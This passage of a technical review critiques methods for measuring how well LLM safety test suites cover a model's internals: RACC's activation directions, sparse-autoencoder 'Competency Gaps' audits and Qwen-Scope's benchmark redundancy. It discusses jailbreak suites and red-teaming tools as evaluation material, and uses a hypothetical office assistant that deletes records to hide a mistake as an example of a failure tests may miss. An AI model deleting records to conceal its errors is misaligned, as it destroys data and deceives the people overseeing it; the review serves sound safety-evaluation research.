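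The gap is this large partly because of how the baseline works. Plain neuron coverage rose by only 0.56% when benign prompts were added to the SorryBench suite, because it was already at about 99%. Most of the 21.56% comes from criteria that start from very low values. One of them counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons, and the plain ORBench suite reached only about five. Benign prompts raised that count by 84% on average, but this was only two to eight extra patterns per model. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because on both benchmarks each of the five neuron-level criteria rose more for benign prompts than for any other addition.

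RACC did less well with paraphrases. On ORBench, paraphrases raised its average coverage by 6.74%, more than half the increase from new harmful prompts. They raised top-k coverage by 15.36%, slightly more than the 15.19% from new prompts. Vicuna wrote the paraphrases, so a few may have changed the original meaning.

### Larger models, smaller calibration sets and practical uses

The pattern also held on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, where benign prompts raised RACC's average on SorryBench by less than 0.5% and the neuron-level average by more than 25%. In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues report that RACC responds to the range of harm categories in a suite as well as to the number of successful attacks, which they take as evidence that it does more than detect jailbreaks.

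Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for measuring variety inside the model. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, they also applied PCA to activations, and found that families of jailbreaks with quite different wording overlapped substantially in the activation space. Choosing adversarial examples to cover that space made safety training more efficient than choosing them for varied text. However, their experiment was about training data, and a good training set is not necessarily a good test suite.

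Wei and colleagues also reduced the calibration set, using the smaller Vicuna and SorryBench. The figures are again rises in RACC's average.

| Calibration prompts | Further harmful prompts | Paraphrases | Benign prompts | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.71% | 0.96% | 0.06% | 0.73% |
| 20 | 3.70% | 2.80% | 2.23% | 4.56% |
| 50 | 6.04% | 3.39% | 1.13% | 8.31% |
| 100 | 5.76% | 2.79% | 0.22% | 10.20% |

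With ten calibration prompts, jailbreaks raised the score less than paraphrases did. With 20 or more, jailbreaks raised it more, as Wei and colleagues wanted, and they conclude that the calibration set need not be large or carefully chosen. Such small sets inevitably lose some detail, because the differences between $n$ prompts and their average span at most $n-1$ dimensions. Ten prompts can therefore yield at most nine meaningful directions, and 20 can yield at most 19. The 128 directions that they tried in another experiment would need at least 129 calibration prompts, more than the usual 100.

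As a practical test, Wei and colleagues simulated a stream of candidate prompts that was 50% new harmful prompts, 40% paraphrases and 10% benign prompts. They started from a suite of 200 prompts and selected a candidate only if it raised coverage by more than a set threshold. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts selected using RACC's average were new harmful prompts, compared with 39% for the neuron-level average, which is below the 50% expected from random selection. On ORBench the figures were 67% and 50%. RACC's advantage varied by model and almost disappeared on ORBench with Llama (57% against 56%). The threshold was also set separately for the two kinds of measure, which could account for some of the difference.

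They then applied the same method to a pool of jailbreak attempts, half of which had succeeded. Of the attempts RACC selected, 83% had succeeded on SorryBench and 71% on ORBench. The neuron-level average was 53% and 47%, no better than chance.

### Results that do not fit

Not all six criteria follow the average. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised safety feature coverage by 5.01%, slightly less than the 5.18% from ordinary harmful prompts. Replacing ordinary prompts with successful jailbreaks lowered boundary coverage by 0.39%.

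Saturation is a bigger problem. On Qwen, the plain SorryBench suite already had pairwise coverage of 1.00 and safety feature coverage of 0.99. On ORBench both were 1.00, so adding prompts could not raise them. Benign prompts don't raise these scores on Qwen, but only because the scores have almost no room to rise. The likely cause is that Wei and colleagues used the same thresholds for every model, although the typical size of activations differs between models.

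Their remedy, AdaRACC, sets the thresholds automatically from the calibration data. For safety feature coverage, for example, it uses the 90th percentile of the absolute calibration scores. But it confines each threshold to the range they had already tried by hand, and the reported tests are on Vicuna, which did not have the problem. So it's unclear whether AdaRACC would help on Qwen.

Wei and colleagues tested Vicuna with three settings for each criterion on both benchmarks, which makes 36 comparisons. Successful jailbreaks raised coverage more than ordinary harmful prompts did in four of these, less in 29, and by the same amount in three. The researchers nevertheless describe the rise from jailbreaks as consistently and substantially larger. That description fits the results in an earlier version of the paper, which called the method RACA and averaged the SorryBench results over all three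 models. In that version, jailbreaks raised coverage more in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The figures for the same model also change a good deal between experiments. The table shows the results for Vicuna on SorryBench at the default settings from four parts of the study. The figures in the last row, and the jailbreak figure in the first, are mean increases across the six criteria.

| Experiment | Further harmful prompts | Paraphrases | Benign prompts | Successful jailbreaks |
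|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.62% | 1.30% | 1.00% | 7.63% |
| Size of calibration set | 5.76% | 2.79% | 0.22% | 10.20% |
| Number of directions | 7.65% | 6.35% | 5.01% | 7.94% |
| Thresholds | 7.51% | 1.62% | 1.32% | 4.53% |

Different random draws of prompts could explain this, and the suites may have differed in size. The rise from benign prompts ranges from 0.22% to 5.01%, and jailbreaks raise coverage much more than ordinary prompts in one row and much less in another. The tables give single figures without margins of error. RACC's advantage over the neuron-level criteria on benign prompts is large enough to hold despite this much noise, but the Vicuna results are too noisy to support the claim that jailbreaks raise RACC coverage more than other harmful prompts do.

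### The sign of a direction and the meaning of a pair

PCA determines a line but not which direction along it is positive. Both $v_j$ and $-v_j$ are valid, and the software chooses between them arbitrarily, so whether a signed score passes a threshold can depend on that choice.

If we add a fourth test to the two-direction example, with a deception score of 1 and a harassment score of −8, SFC stays at 50% because no harassment score is above 5. Reversing the harassment direction turns −8 into 8 and raises SFC to 100%. But test 3 now scores 3 and −4, so no test scores above 2.5 on both directions, and PCC falls from 100% to 0%. Both criteria change even though the suite and the model are the same. Cluster coverage is unaffected, because reversing a direction moves the tests and the cluster centres together.

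Wei and colleagues describe the score as the magnitude of the projection, but their formula has no absolute value. AdaRACC, however, computes its thresholds from absolute values. In addition, one of their example prompts falls in the lowest intensity bin on all 64 directions. If the bins ran from the most negative score to the most positive, that prompt would have to be near the negative extreme on 64 independent directions, which is hard to believe. So the program probably uses absolute values, in which case the arbitrary sign doesn't matter.

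Taking absolute values also has a drawback, because the two ends of a direction can mean different things. Kang and colleagues found that, for mathematical texts, the main direction in Llama 3 had symbolic calculus at its positive end and conceptual reasoning about discrete problems, such as graphs, at its negative end. In Qwen's main direction, symbolic calculus was at the negative end and had a different opposite. If a safety direction had fraud at one end and weapons at the other, a suite with only fraud prompts would still count as covering the whole direction. Counting each end separately, as 128 units instead of 64, would fix this with little extra work.

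Pairwise coverage (PCC) also requires much less than a covering array, despite its name. For each pair of directions, a covering array includes tests with both present, only one present, and neither present, but PCC counts only joint presence. A single prompt that scored high on all 64 directions would bring PCC to 100%, even if the suite never tested deception without harassment, or either without weapons. DeepCT's dense coverage, applied to the 64 directions, would count all four combinations for each pair, or 8,064 in total, which is still manageable.

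### Coverage or attack success

RACC is designed to give a higher score to a suite that contains more successful jailbreaks. This doesn't quite match the ordinary meaning of coverage. If a developer retrains a model until it refuses every prompt in a suite, the suite still contains the same requests, so it still tests the same situations. But if successful jailbreaks raise the score, an evaluator can never reach high coverage on a very safe model, which is where evaluators most need high coverage to support a clean result.

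*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) defines coverage as a red-teaming system's ability to find risks across policy categories, where red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. By this definition, a higher value can mean either that the red team is better or that the model is less safe. The measure is reasonable for comparing red teams on one model, but it does not show what a test suite has missed.

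RACC's formulas avoid the worst of this problem because they use only the activations on the prompt, not the answer. Success still affects the choice of calibration prompts and the standard by which Wei and colleagues judge the criteria. Kim and colleagues objected to the same standard when it was used to support NLC, which had to rank adversarial images above ordinary ones. If they are right, the 5.01% and 5.18% on SorryBench don't count against safety feature coverage, since a new harmful prompt can fill a gap whether or not the model refuses it.

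Of the selected attempts, 83% had succeeded, which is the closest RACC comes to showing that its coverage predicts failures. But the directions come largely from successful jailbreaks in the same benchmark, so a prompt may score well because it resembles attacks that already worked. If so, RACC is useful for finding more such attacks but provides little information about kinds of failure nobody has seen yet.

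### Do the directions track harm?

All the calibration prompts are harmful, so PCA finds how harmful requests differ from one another, not how they differ from harmless ones. Some of the differences it finds may be in wording. For example, the two prompts that Wei and colleagues show for the weapons direction are the same question with a different weapon filled in, and both of their prompts for the sexual-content direction ask the model to explain a concept and its implications.

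Two more of the paper's examples are hard to explain if the directions measure danger. The prompt that increased pairwise coverage most, by activating 24 directions at once, is a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers, although it is in ORBench-Toxic. A request to create a dangerous virus is in the lowest bin on all 64 directions. That made it the best prompt for intensity coverage, because few other prompts reach those bins. It would probably add nothing to safety feature coverage.

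Wei and colleagues cite several studies in support of safety directions and write that these directions carry over to unfamiliar prompts. One of those studies, by Wang and colleagues with Wei as joint first author, came close to the opposite conclusion. Its classifiers, trained on activations to detect malicious prompts, had largely learned wording. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on familiar data, usually with over 95% accuracy. The classifiers trained on activations also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". RACC's directions are not trained classifiers, so they may not share this weakness, but that difference alone doesn't rule it out.

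Those classifiers easily distinguished Alpaca's instructions from familiar collections of harmful prompts. Alpaca's benign prompts are therefore an easy test for RACC too, because their style alone could keep them from raising its score. Wang and colleagues' altered prompts, which replace the bomb with bread, would be a harder test. If they raised RACC's score as much as the originals did, the directions would be responding more to the form of harmful requests than to their content.

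### Gaps that the calibration set passes on

People wrote the list of 44 harm categories in SorryBench, the benchmark that supplies RACC's 100 calibration prompts, an average of about two per category. If a kind of harm is missing from the list, the prompts will not vary in that respect, and PCA is unlikely to find a direction for it. People therefore still decide which part of the model's activity RACC measures, even though its units come from inside the model.

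The evidence for RACC is somewhat circular because the calibration prompts, the plain suites and the successful jailbreaks all come from the same benchmark. The tests show that directions drawn from one sample of a benchmark respond to another sample of it, but not that RACC would detect a harm the benchmark leaves out.

RACC could miss such a harm for the same reason it leaves out benign prompts. It discards whatever lies outside its 64 directions, and a new kind of dangerous request may lie outside them too. Wei and colleagues report as a strength that RACC is sensitive to how well a suite matches the safety concepts in focus. This sensitivity is useful when the evaluator knows which concepts matter, but it is a danger if some have been overlooked.

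Suppose an evaluator calibrates RACC for the office assistant on prompts in which the assistant could delete records, and every prompt names an invented company. The model's representation of the scenario as fictional is then about equally strong in all of them, so it becomes part of the average $\mu$. RACC subtracts $\mu$ before running PCA, and because the prompts hardly differ in this respect, none of the main directions will track it. If the evaluator later adds a prompt with a real hospital, its activations may be far from the others along the "fictional scenario" direction, but RACC doesn't measure that direction. Calibrating on a mixture of real and invented companies would solve the problem, but the evaluator would first have to think of that distinction.

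Wei and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They acknowledge that their coverage depends on benchmark labels, so it would inherit any labelling errors and missing categories, and they suggest extending RACC to new lists of harms and to other languages. They also note that their constructed suites may not capture every failure found in a real audit, and that they tested no model above 13 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot compute RACC for a model whose developer keeps its activations private. In their defence, Wei and colleagues say that they checked each of the desired properties separately and that the two practical uses provide evidence beyond the scores. However, both uses relied on the same two benchmarks, so neither tests what happens when a category is missing.

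A direct test would be to leave one of SorryBench's 44 categories out of the calibration set, add successful jailbreaks from that category to a suite, and measure how much the score rises. A rise similar to that from other harmful prompts would show that the directions generalise beyond the calibration categories. If the score rose as little as it does for benign prompts, an evaluator could not use RACC to tell a missing kind of harm from an irrelevant prompt.

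## Auditing benchmarks with sparse-autoencoder features

RACC can overlook a kind of harm because its directions come from a small, hand-picked set of harmful prompts. A sparse autoencoder depends less on such choices because its developers train it on a large collection of general text. Its dictionary contains tens of thousands of features, most of which are unrelated to any particular benchmark. An evaluator can run a benchmark through the model, list the features that the benchmark never activates, and read their labels to find out what the benchmark leaves out.

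*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to look for neglected topics in more than a dozen benchmarks. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team at Alibaba, 2026) used it to find benchmarks that duplicate one another. Both papers mainly studied tests of knowledge and reasoning, so their results are only indirectly relevant to safety evaluations.

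### Benchmark gaps and model gaps

Bohacek and colleagues' method, Competency Gaps, looks for benchmark gaps (topics that the model has a feature for but the benchmark hardly tests) and model gaps (topics on which the model scores badly). A safety evaluator worries most about topics that are both, because the model would fail on them and the benchmark would not reveal it.

The method starts by averaging each feature's activation over the tokens of a question. If question $i$ has $n_i$ tokens and $g_c(i,j)$ is the activation of feature $c$ on token $j$, the activation score is

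$$s_{c,i}=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} g_c(i,j)$$

Dividing by length keeps long questions from dominating the results, but it has the same drawback as Ren and colleagues' averages over tokens. A feature that fires once, with a value of 5, scores 0.5 in a ten-token question but only 0.005 in a thousand-token one.

Coverage compares a feature's total score over the benchmark with the total for the average feature. With $K$ features in the dictionary,

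$$\text{coverage}(c)=\frac{\sum_i s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'=1}^{K}\sum_i s_{c',i}}$$

The performance score is the model's average result on the questions, weighted by how strongly each question activates the feature. If $m_i$ is the result on question $i$, from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{performance}(c)=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has three questions and the dictionary has three features.

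| | Percentages | Football | Refusing a request | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | right |
| Question 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | right |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | wrong |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | |
| Coverage | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | |
| Performance | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | |

The average total is 1.0, so each feature's coverage equals its total. Football has the highest coverage, and refusing a request has the lowest.

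This coverage is a ratio to an average, not a share of units reached, so adding tests can lower it. Adding a fourth question that activates only the football feature, with a score of 3.0, doubles the average total to 2.0. Coverage of percentages then falls from 1.0 to 0.5, although the questions about percentages haven't changed. Kim and colleagues criticised NLC for the same lack of monotonicity.

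For a suite of benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues average each feature's coverage over the benchmarks. They call a feature missing if this average is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. Of the remaining features, they call the lowest tenth underrepresented and the highest tenth overrepresented. These two labels are relative, so any suite, however thorough, has as many underrepresented features as overrepresented ones. They call a feature a model gap if its average performance score is below the same threshold.

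### What ten benchmarks left out

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks: two on factual accuracy, two on mathematics, four on reasoning and two on social bias. Most features had low coverage, while a few had very high coverage. One of the ten best-covered features was for discussions of English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams, although none of the benchmarks is about football.

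Bohacek and colleagues found that the whole suite missed 314 features, or about 1%. Each individual benchmark except Vectara, which tests whether a model summarises documents accurately, missed at least 30%. This is not necessarily a fault, since a mathematics test does not need to cover cooking.

The features with the least coverage often concerned the model's own role and limits. One of the bottom ten was labeled "The assistant should maintain professional boundaries when asked to roleplay". The 314 missing features included ones for explaining the assistant's limitations, explaining why it needs more information, and regulatory compliance.

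These gaps matter for safety, but the choice of benchmarks could explain them. None of the ten benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a reader could have expected from the list alone that features for refusing and setting boundaries would have low coverage.

The method also uses only the questions in these benchmarks, not the model's answers. A feature for an assistant explaining its limitations might fire mainly while the model writes such an explanation. Bohacek and colleagues included answers in a separate analysis of Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. A feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered, so leaving out the answers probably does not explain the whole pattern.

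The SAE's training data also matters. Goodfire, the company that made the SAE, trained it on conversations between people and chatbots. Such data should produce many features about what "the assistant" is doing, and exam questions are unlikely to activate them.

Before releasing the SAE, Goodfire removed about 30% of its features. Some were dead (they never activated), and others related to harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. This is consistent with Bohacek and colleagues' study, which counts 45,199 labelled features from a dictionary of about 65,536. An audit cannot report a feature as missing from a benchmark if the SAE's maker has deleted it from the dictionary, so a safety benchmark that never mentioned certain violent crimes could appear to have no gap there. Goodfire removed only about 3.5% of the features from its SAE for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and it lets safety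 researchers apply to study the features it filters out.

The expanded version of the study, for ICML 2026, covers five models and adds several well-known benchmarks. It contains the best evidence that the method can find real omissions, because Bohacek and colleagues compared some of the gaps with the benchmarks' contents. In SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in existing software, "compilation" and "computer security" were among the most underrepresented features. The benchmark draws on twelve software projects, none of which is a compiler or a security tool.

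They looked for pairs of features that rarely occurred together in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The pair "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict" suggested the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the pair "Historical events and organizations" and "Saudi Arabia/Middle East" suggested the Arab Spring. A keyword search and a manual review found no questions about either event.

Checking these pairs is clearly better than counting features one at a time, which would have missed both gaps if MMLU mentioned Cuba in one question and war in another. But the experiment's dictionary had more than 150,000 features, which form over 11 billion pairs. Nearly all of these pairs will be absent from any benchmark, and most are meaningless. Someone still has to recognise the few that matter, and a person who knows that a history test should include the Cuban Missile Crisis could search for it directly.

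### A language model decides what is relevant

Reading the labels of tens of thousands of features by hand is impractical. Bohacek and colleagues gave a Gemini model the list of missing features and a description of the benchmark, and asked which features the benchmark should include. For AGI Eval, a collection of exam questions, the model picked "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". For LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning, its choices included "Mathematical and logical concepts across multiple languages".

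Whether a logic test should cover several languages depends on what its designers want to measure, not on the model's internals. The features come from inside the network, but deciding which missing features count as gaps takes a judgement about scope, as designing a scenario grid does. Here a language model makes that judgement, following instructions that people wrote.

The wording of the filtering prompt can also affect the findings. The prompt used for the whole suite specified features that are critical to evaluating language models and gave examples, including "metacognition (ability to reject responses, reasoning about instructions, etc.)". Metacognition features are then prominent in the results. The prompt can't be the only reason, because similar features were also in the bottom ten by coverage, a ranking based only on activations. But a prompt that mentioned privacy or medical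 advice would probably have produced a different list of important gaps.

In a more systematic check, Gemini labelled every feature as relevant or irrelevant to each benchmark. It considered 4.9% of Llama's features relevant to WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and 34.5% relevant to Vectara. It judged 30.7% of Llama's features relevant to Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, but 53.1% of the features from a smaller dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Coverage measured as a percentage of relevant features would therefore have a different denominator for each dictionary, even with the same benchmark and judge.

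Feature labels can mislead the judge as well. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the features missing from the entire suite was labeled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", even though the suite contained two mathematics benchmarks, one of which has trigonometry questions. The feature presumably responds to something narrower than its label describes. An evaluator who trusted the label would add more trigonometry questions and might still not activate the feature.

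### Low scores on topics that nobody tested

Bohacek and colleagues report that Llama did well on features related to coding and to expressing a commitment to help. It did worst on features such as "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". They link this contrast to sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user, and count it as a known weakness that they rediscovered with the method.

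This reading of the scores is doubtful. A feature's performance score measures how well the model answered the questions on which the feature fired, not how well it did what the label describes. In the three-question example, the "refusing a request" feature scores zero only because it fired faintly on a football question that the model got wrong, and the model had no opportunity to refuse anything. None of the ten benchmarks scores refusals of harmful requests either, so a low score on a refusal feature is not evidence that Llama refuses badly.

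Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which they call the hard-question confound. If a feature tends to fire on difficult questions, it will have a low score even when its topic has nothing to do with the difficulty. Features with little coverage are especially vulnerable, because one or two hard questions can determine their scores. For some models, the study limits its examples to features with at least 50 supporting questions in at least five benchmarks, but its definition of a model gap has no such minimum.

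As further validation, they compared their model gaps with the weaknesses that two existing tools, garak and AutoDetect, found from behaviour alone. AutoDetect uses language models to write and grade increasingly difficult questions, while garak probes models for vulnerabilities. Gemini matched each tool's categories to SAE features. The method recovered almost all the weaknesses the tools had found, but this is much less impressive given the full counts.

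| Tool and model | Categories compared | Weak according to the tool | Of those, flagged by Competency Gaps | Other categories flagged by Competency Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, Llama | 11 | 3 | 3 | 6 of 8 |
| garak, Gemma | 11 | 9 | 9 | 2 of 2 |
| AutoDetect, Llama | 116 | 43 | 42 | 73 of 73 |
| AutoDetect, Gemma | 116 | 43 | 43 | 73 of 73 |

Competency Gaps flagged 251 of the 254 categories in the table as weaknesses. Flagging every category would have recovered slightly more of the other tools' findings. Bohacek and colleagues present the extra categories as weaknesses that the other tools missed. Some may be, but on Llama, Competency Gaps was at least as likely to flag AutoDetect's strong categories as its weak ones.

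This is probably because the method labels so many features as gaps. It identified more than 8,000 gaps outside garak's categories in Llama and more than 10,000 in Gemma, whose dictionary has about 16,000 features. If 62% of features are gaps, five features picked at random will include at least one gap over 99% of the time. These numbers are also hard to reconcile with a threshold of 0.007, which would mean almost no correct answers, so the comparison may have used a looser rule.

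Bohacek and colleagues tested one suspected model gap directly in a small experiment. Qwen3-4B had a low score on a feature for foreign languages and names, so they wrote a logic puzzle in two versions that differed only in whether the two characters had names. The model solved the puzzle in eight of ten attempts when the characters were unnamed, but in three of ten when they were called Omar and Mahmoud.

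This is the right kind of test, because it varies one property and measures behaviour. The evaluator of the office assistant needs a very similar test with real and invented company names. The result is less certain, because with ten attempts per version, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The test also compares names with no names, so it can't show that foreign names are the problem. A third version with names such as Emily and Jack would have shown whether the effect came from foreign names or from names in general, and several different puzzles would have shown whether it was specific to this one.

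### Three robustness checks

To test whether the results depend on which questions are in the benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions. On Llama, the standard deviation was 0.014 for performance scores and 0.025 for coverage scores, so the scores are fairly stable under random sampling. However, these figures summarize all features and don't show how many moved on or off the missing list, where the threshold is only 0.007. Random sampling also can't detect a bias that all the questions share, such as coming from exams, because every smaller set would have the same bias.

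In another check, they removed the 100 questions most closely associated with the 100 best-performing features, and the median performance score fell by 0.6%. When they did the same for the 100 worst-performing features, it rose by 1.3%. On Gemma, the score fell by 0.8% in the first case and rose by 0.5% in the second.

Bohacek and colleagues see this as evidence that the features carry meaningful information about topics. But a high performance score means the model did well on the questions that activate the feature, so removing those questions removes mostly good results. Given the formula, we would expect some fall in the median even if the features were arbitrary groupings of questions. Removing the same number of equally easy questions unrelated to those features would have been a more informative comparison.

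As a last check, they ran the benchmarks through Gemma 2 2B and its SAE instead of Llama and its SAE, but kept Llama's answers for the performance scores. The overall distributions were similar, and so were some themes. For example, both SAEs had features about factual accuracy among the least covered. Other matches were looser. Among the worst-performing features, they matched Llama's "Explaining time requirements and duration" with Gemma's "Dates and numeric sequences". They stress that the agreement is between themes, not individual features.

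This is reassuring for an evaluator whose model has no SAE, but it weakens one argument for looking inside the model. Bohacek and colleagues chose SAE features over text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text produced by a separate model) because they wanted the analysis to reflect what the tested model represents. If Gemma's features lead to much the same conclusions about Llama, the method may mostly measure what the benchmark texts are about. That could still be useful, but it would miss a cue that Llama represents and Gemma does not.

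An SAE's dictionary of features comes from outside the benchmark, so auditors can use it to notice what the benchmark leaves out. Methods that only sort the existing questions lack this advantage. EvalTree, for example, groups a benchmark's questions by the skills they require and finds groups on which the model does badly, but it has no group for a skill that the benchmark never tests.

### Footprints and saturation

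Developers run many benchmarks on many versions of a model, and the evaluation chapter of *Qwen-Scope* starts from the concern that much of this work may be unnecessary. For example, the Qwen team compares a question from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, with one from MATH, a set of competition problems. One asks what percentage of a person's spools of thread are blue, and the other asks what percentage of a person's socks are red. A model that can solve one can almost certainly solve the other.

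The team treats each SAE feature as a "micro-capability". The set $F(x)$ contains the features that are above zero on the last token of question $x$. The feature footprint of a benchmark $D$ is the set of features that at least one question activates:

$$F(D)=\bigcup_{x\in D}F(x)$$

This measure records which features appear, but does not divide by a total number of features. The last token can carry information about the whole question through the attention layers. But the SAEs keep only the 50 or 100 largest feature values per token, so reading only the last token adds at most 50 or 100 features per question. The 12 prompts for the office assistant could cover at most 1,200 features, from a dictionary of between 32,000 and 128,000.

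A saturation curve shows how quickly a growing sample of questions fills the footprint. The value $c_n$ is the average share of the footprint that $n$ randomly chosen questions reach. If the curve rises steeply and then flattens, most questions are repeating features that others have already activated. The team summarises the curve for a benchmark of $N$ questions as its feature redundancy:

$$\hat R(D)=\frac{1}{|F(D)|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}c_n$$

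Dividing by the size of the footprint gives a lower redundancy to benchmarks that activate more features. Here are two imaginary benchmarks with three questions each:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 activates | percentages, money | percentages, money |
| Question 2 activates | percentages, money | geometry, time |
| Question 3 activates | percentages, time | probability, speed |
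| Size of footprint | 3 | 6 |
| Share reached by 1, 2 and 3 questions | 67%, 89%, 100% | 33%, 67%, 100% |
| Feature redundancy | 0.85 | 0.33 |

In benchmark A, the first two questions activate the same features, so removing one would not shrink the footprint. In benchmark B, every question adds two new features.

### Predicting rankings from features

The Qwen team wanted to know whether feature redundancy could replace ranking redundancy, which takes much more compute to measure. To measure ranking redundancy, developers rank a group of models by accuracy on the full benchmark, rank them again on small random subsets of the questions, and compute Kendall's rank correlation between each subset's ranking and the full one. A benchmark has high ranking redundancy if even small subsets put the models in nearly the same order.

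The experiment used 17 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, languages and reasoning, and 26 checkpoints, which are models saved at different stages of training and trained on different mixtures of data. When a benchmark's questions repeated the same features, a few of its questions tended to be enough to rank the checkpoints. The rank correlation between these two kinds of redundancy was about 0.85.

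This is a strong relationship for a measure that requires no scoring of answers. Still, with only 17 benchmarks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95, and several of the benchmarks are versions of MMLU, so they are not independent. Benchmark size could also contribute to the correlation, because a given number of questions is a smaller fraction of a larger benchmark, so both curves tend to flatten earlier relative to its length. Inozemtseva and Holmes controlled for size in software testing by comparing test suites of equal size. The Qwen team instead points to exceptions. GSM8K has 1,319 questions but is more redundant on both measures than a version of MMLU with 3,000, and SuperGPQA has 26,529 but relatively low redundancy. Size therefore does not fully explain the correlation, but controlling for it would show how much remains.

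The team also compared benchmarks with one another. The overlap of benchmark $D_1$ with $D_2$ is the share of the first footprint that the second one also contains:

$$\text{overlap}(D_1,D_2)=\frac{|F(D_1)\cap F(D_2)|}{|F(D_1)|}$$

MATH contains 63% of GSM8K's features, but GSM8K contains only 10% of MATH's. Since the number of shared features is the same in both cases, MATH must have about 6.3 times as many features as GSM8K. This fits the intuition that competition mathematics involves most of the skills in primary-school arithmetic and many others, although MATH is also the larger collection.

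To test whether overlap is related to performance, the team compared eight benchmarks in all 28 possible pairs. For each pair, they calculated a symmetric version of the overlap, which divides by the smaller footprint, and the correlation between the models' scores on the two benchmarks. Pairs with more overlap tended to have more closely correlated scores.

| Correlation between overlap and similarity of scores | Direct | After controlling for MMLU |
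|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| Spearman (ranks) | 0.607 | 0.713 |

The second column corrects for general ability. Checkpoints from later in training tend to do better on everything, so scores on two unrelated benchmarks can rise together. The team used MMLU as a stand-in for general ability and calculated the correlation that remains once its influence is removed:

$$r_{12\cdot M}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1M}\,r_{2M}}{\sqrt{1-r_{1M}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{2M}^2}}$$

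If two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with each other and with MMLU, controlling for MMLU lowers their correlation to 0.47. After this correction, feature overlap predicted the similarity of scores better than before, which suggests that overlap reflects something more specific than general ability. However, the 28 pairs come from only eight benchmarks, so they provide less evidence than 28 independent observations would.

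It is less certain that the shared features are capabilities. *RepBench* (2026) tested a related assumption with directions in the activations of 12 models. For each of 16 capabilities or other targets, it derived a direction from one benchmark, then tried to identify the matching direction from a different benchmark. It picked the right one of the 16 only 21% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Combining three benchmarks on each side of the comparison raised this to 34%. Much of what a single benchmark activates seems to be specific to that benchmark, perhaps including its format and style. SAE features might behave differently from these directions, but a benchmark's footprint probably also mixes features for the capability with features specific to the benchmark.

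### Why a stable ranking can hide a safety failure

The Qwen team concludes that a suite that includes MATH can safely drop GSM8K, because doing so would lose little information for distinguishing models. This may well be true for ranking models, but 37% of GSM8K's features are not in MATH's footprint, so the shorter suite might not test those features at all. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

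Rankings depend on average scores, which a rare failure hardly changes. Suppose a suite has 1,000 safety tests, three of which expose a serious failure. A random subset of 100 tests might reproduce the ranking of the models almost perfectly, but would leave out all three about 73% of the time. Redundant tests are also useful when a model's behaviour varies from one wording or attempt to the next. The Qwen team also notes that redundancy can reduce the variance of a result, and limits its proposal to ranking models efficiently during development.

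Capability scores are also unusually easy to predict from one another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that infers many of a model's benchmark scores from a few measured ones. The most informative benchmarks mostly tested reasoning and mathematics, because reasoning accounts for much of the variation between models. When a few broad abilities explain most scores, a small sample of questions will often rank models correctly, even if it misses thousands of features. There is no reason to assume that safety failures follow the same pattern. A model that reasons better than another may be more or less likely to delete records to hide a mistake, and none of the 17 benchmarks measures this kind of behavior.

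The saturation curve also can't show which features a benchmark misses, because it measures coverage relative to the benchmark's own footprint and so always ends at 100%. The office assistant's 12 prompts would also reach 100% of their own footprint, even though none of them names a real company. To find missing features, an evaluator needs to compare the suite with something outside it, such as the full dictionary or the footprint of ordinary use.

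The Qwen team suggests comparing a new benchmark's footprint with that of the existing suite. If the two overlap little, the benchmark probably tests something new and may be worth adding. But irrelevant text would also overlap little, and the evaluation chapter has no control for this, so it doesn't show that low overlap identifies useful additions.

Neither method would expose the office assistant's invented company names by listing missing features, because the "fictional scenario" feature is active in every test. Competency Gaps might list it as overrepresented, but that group contains about 4,500 features in Llama's dictionary. The list of features that fire in every test would be much shorter, and the Qwen team's program already records the data for it. An evaluator would take the features that all 12 prompts share instead of those that at least one activates:

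$$\bigcap_{x\in D}F(x)$$

This list would contain at most 100 features, since no prompt has more than 100. The list would include "fictional scenario" if that feature were among the strongest on the last token of every prompt.

To test features that the suite misses entirely, an evaluator would need to write prompts that activate them and count the failures. The evaluator should compare that count with the failures from an equal number of new prompts on topics the suite already covers, because any extra tests may find some failures. Neither study did this for safety evaluations, although another chapter of *Qwen-Scope* uses missing features to create safety training data.

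## Filling uncovered features with new data: does behaviour change?

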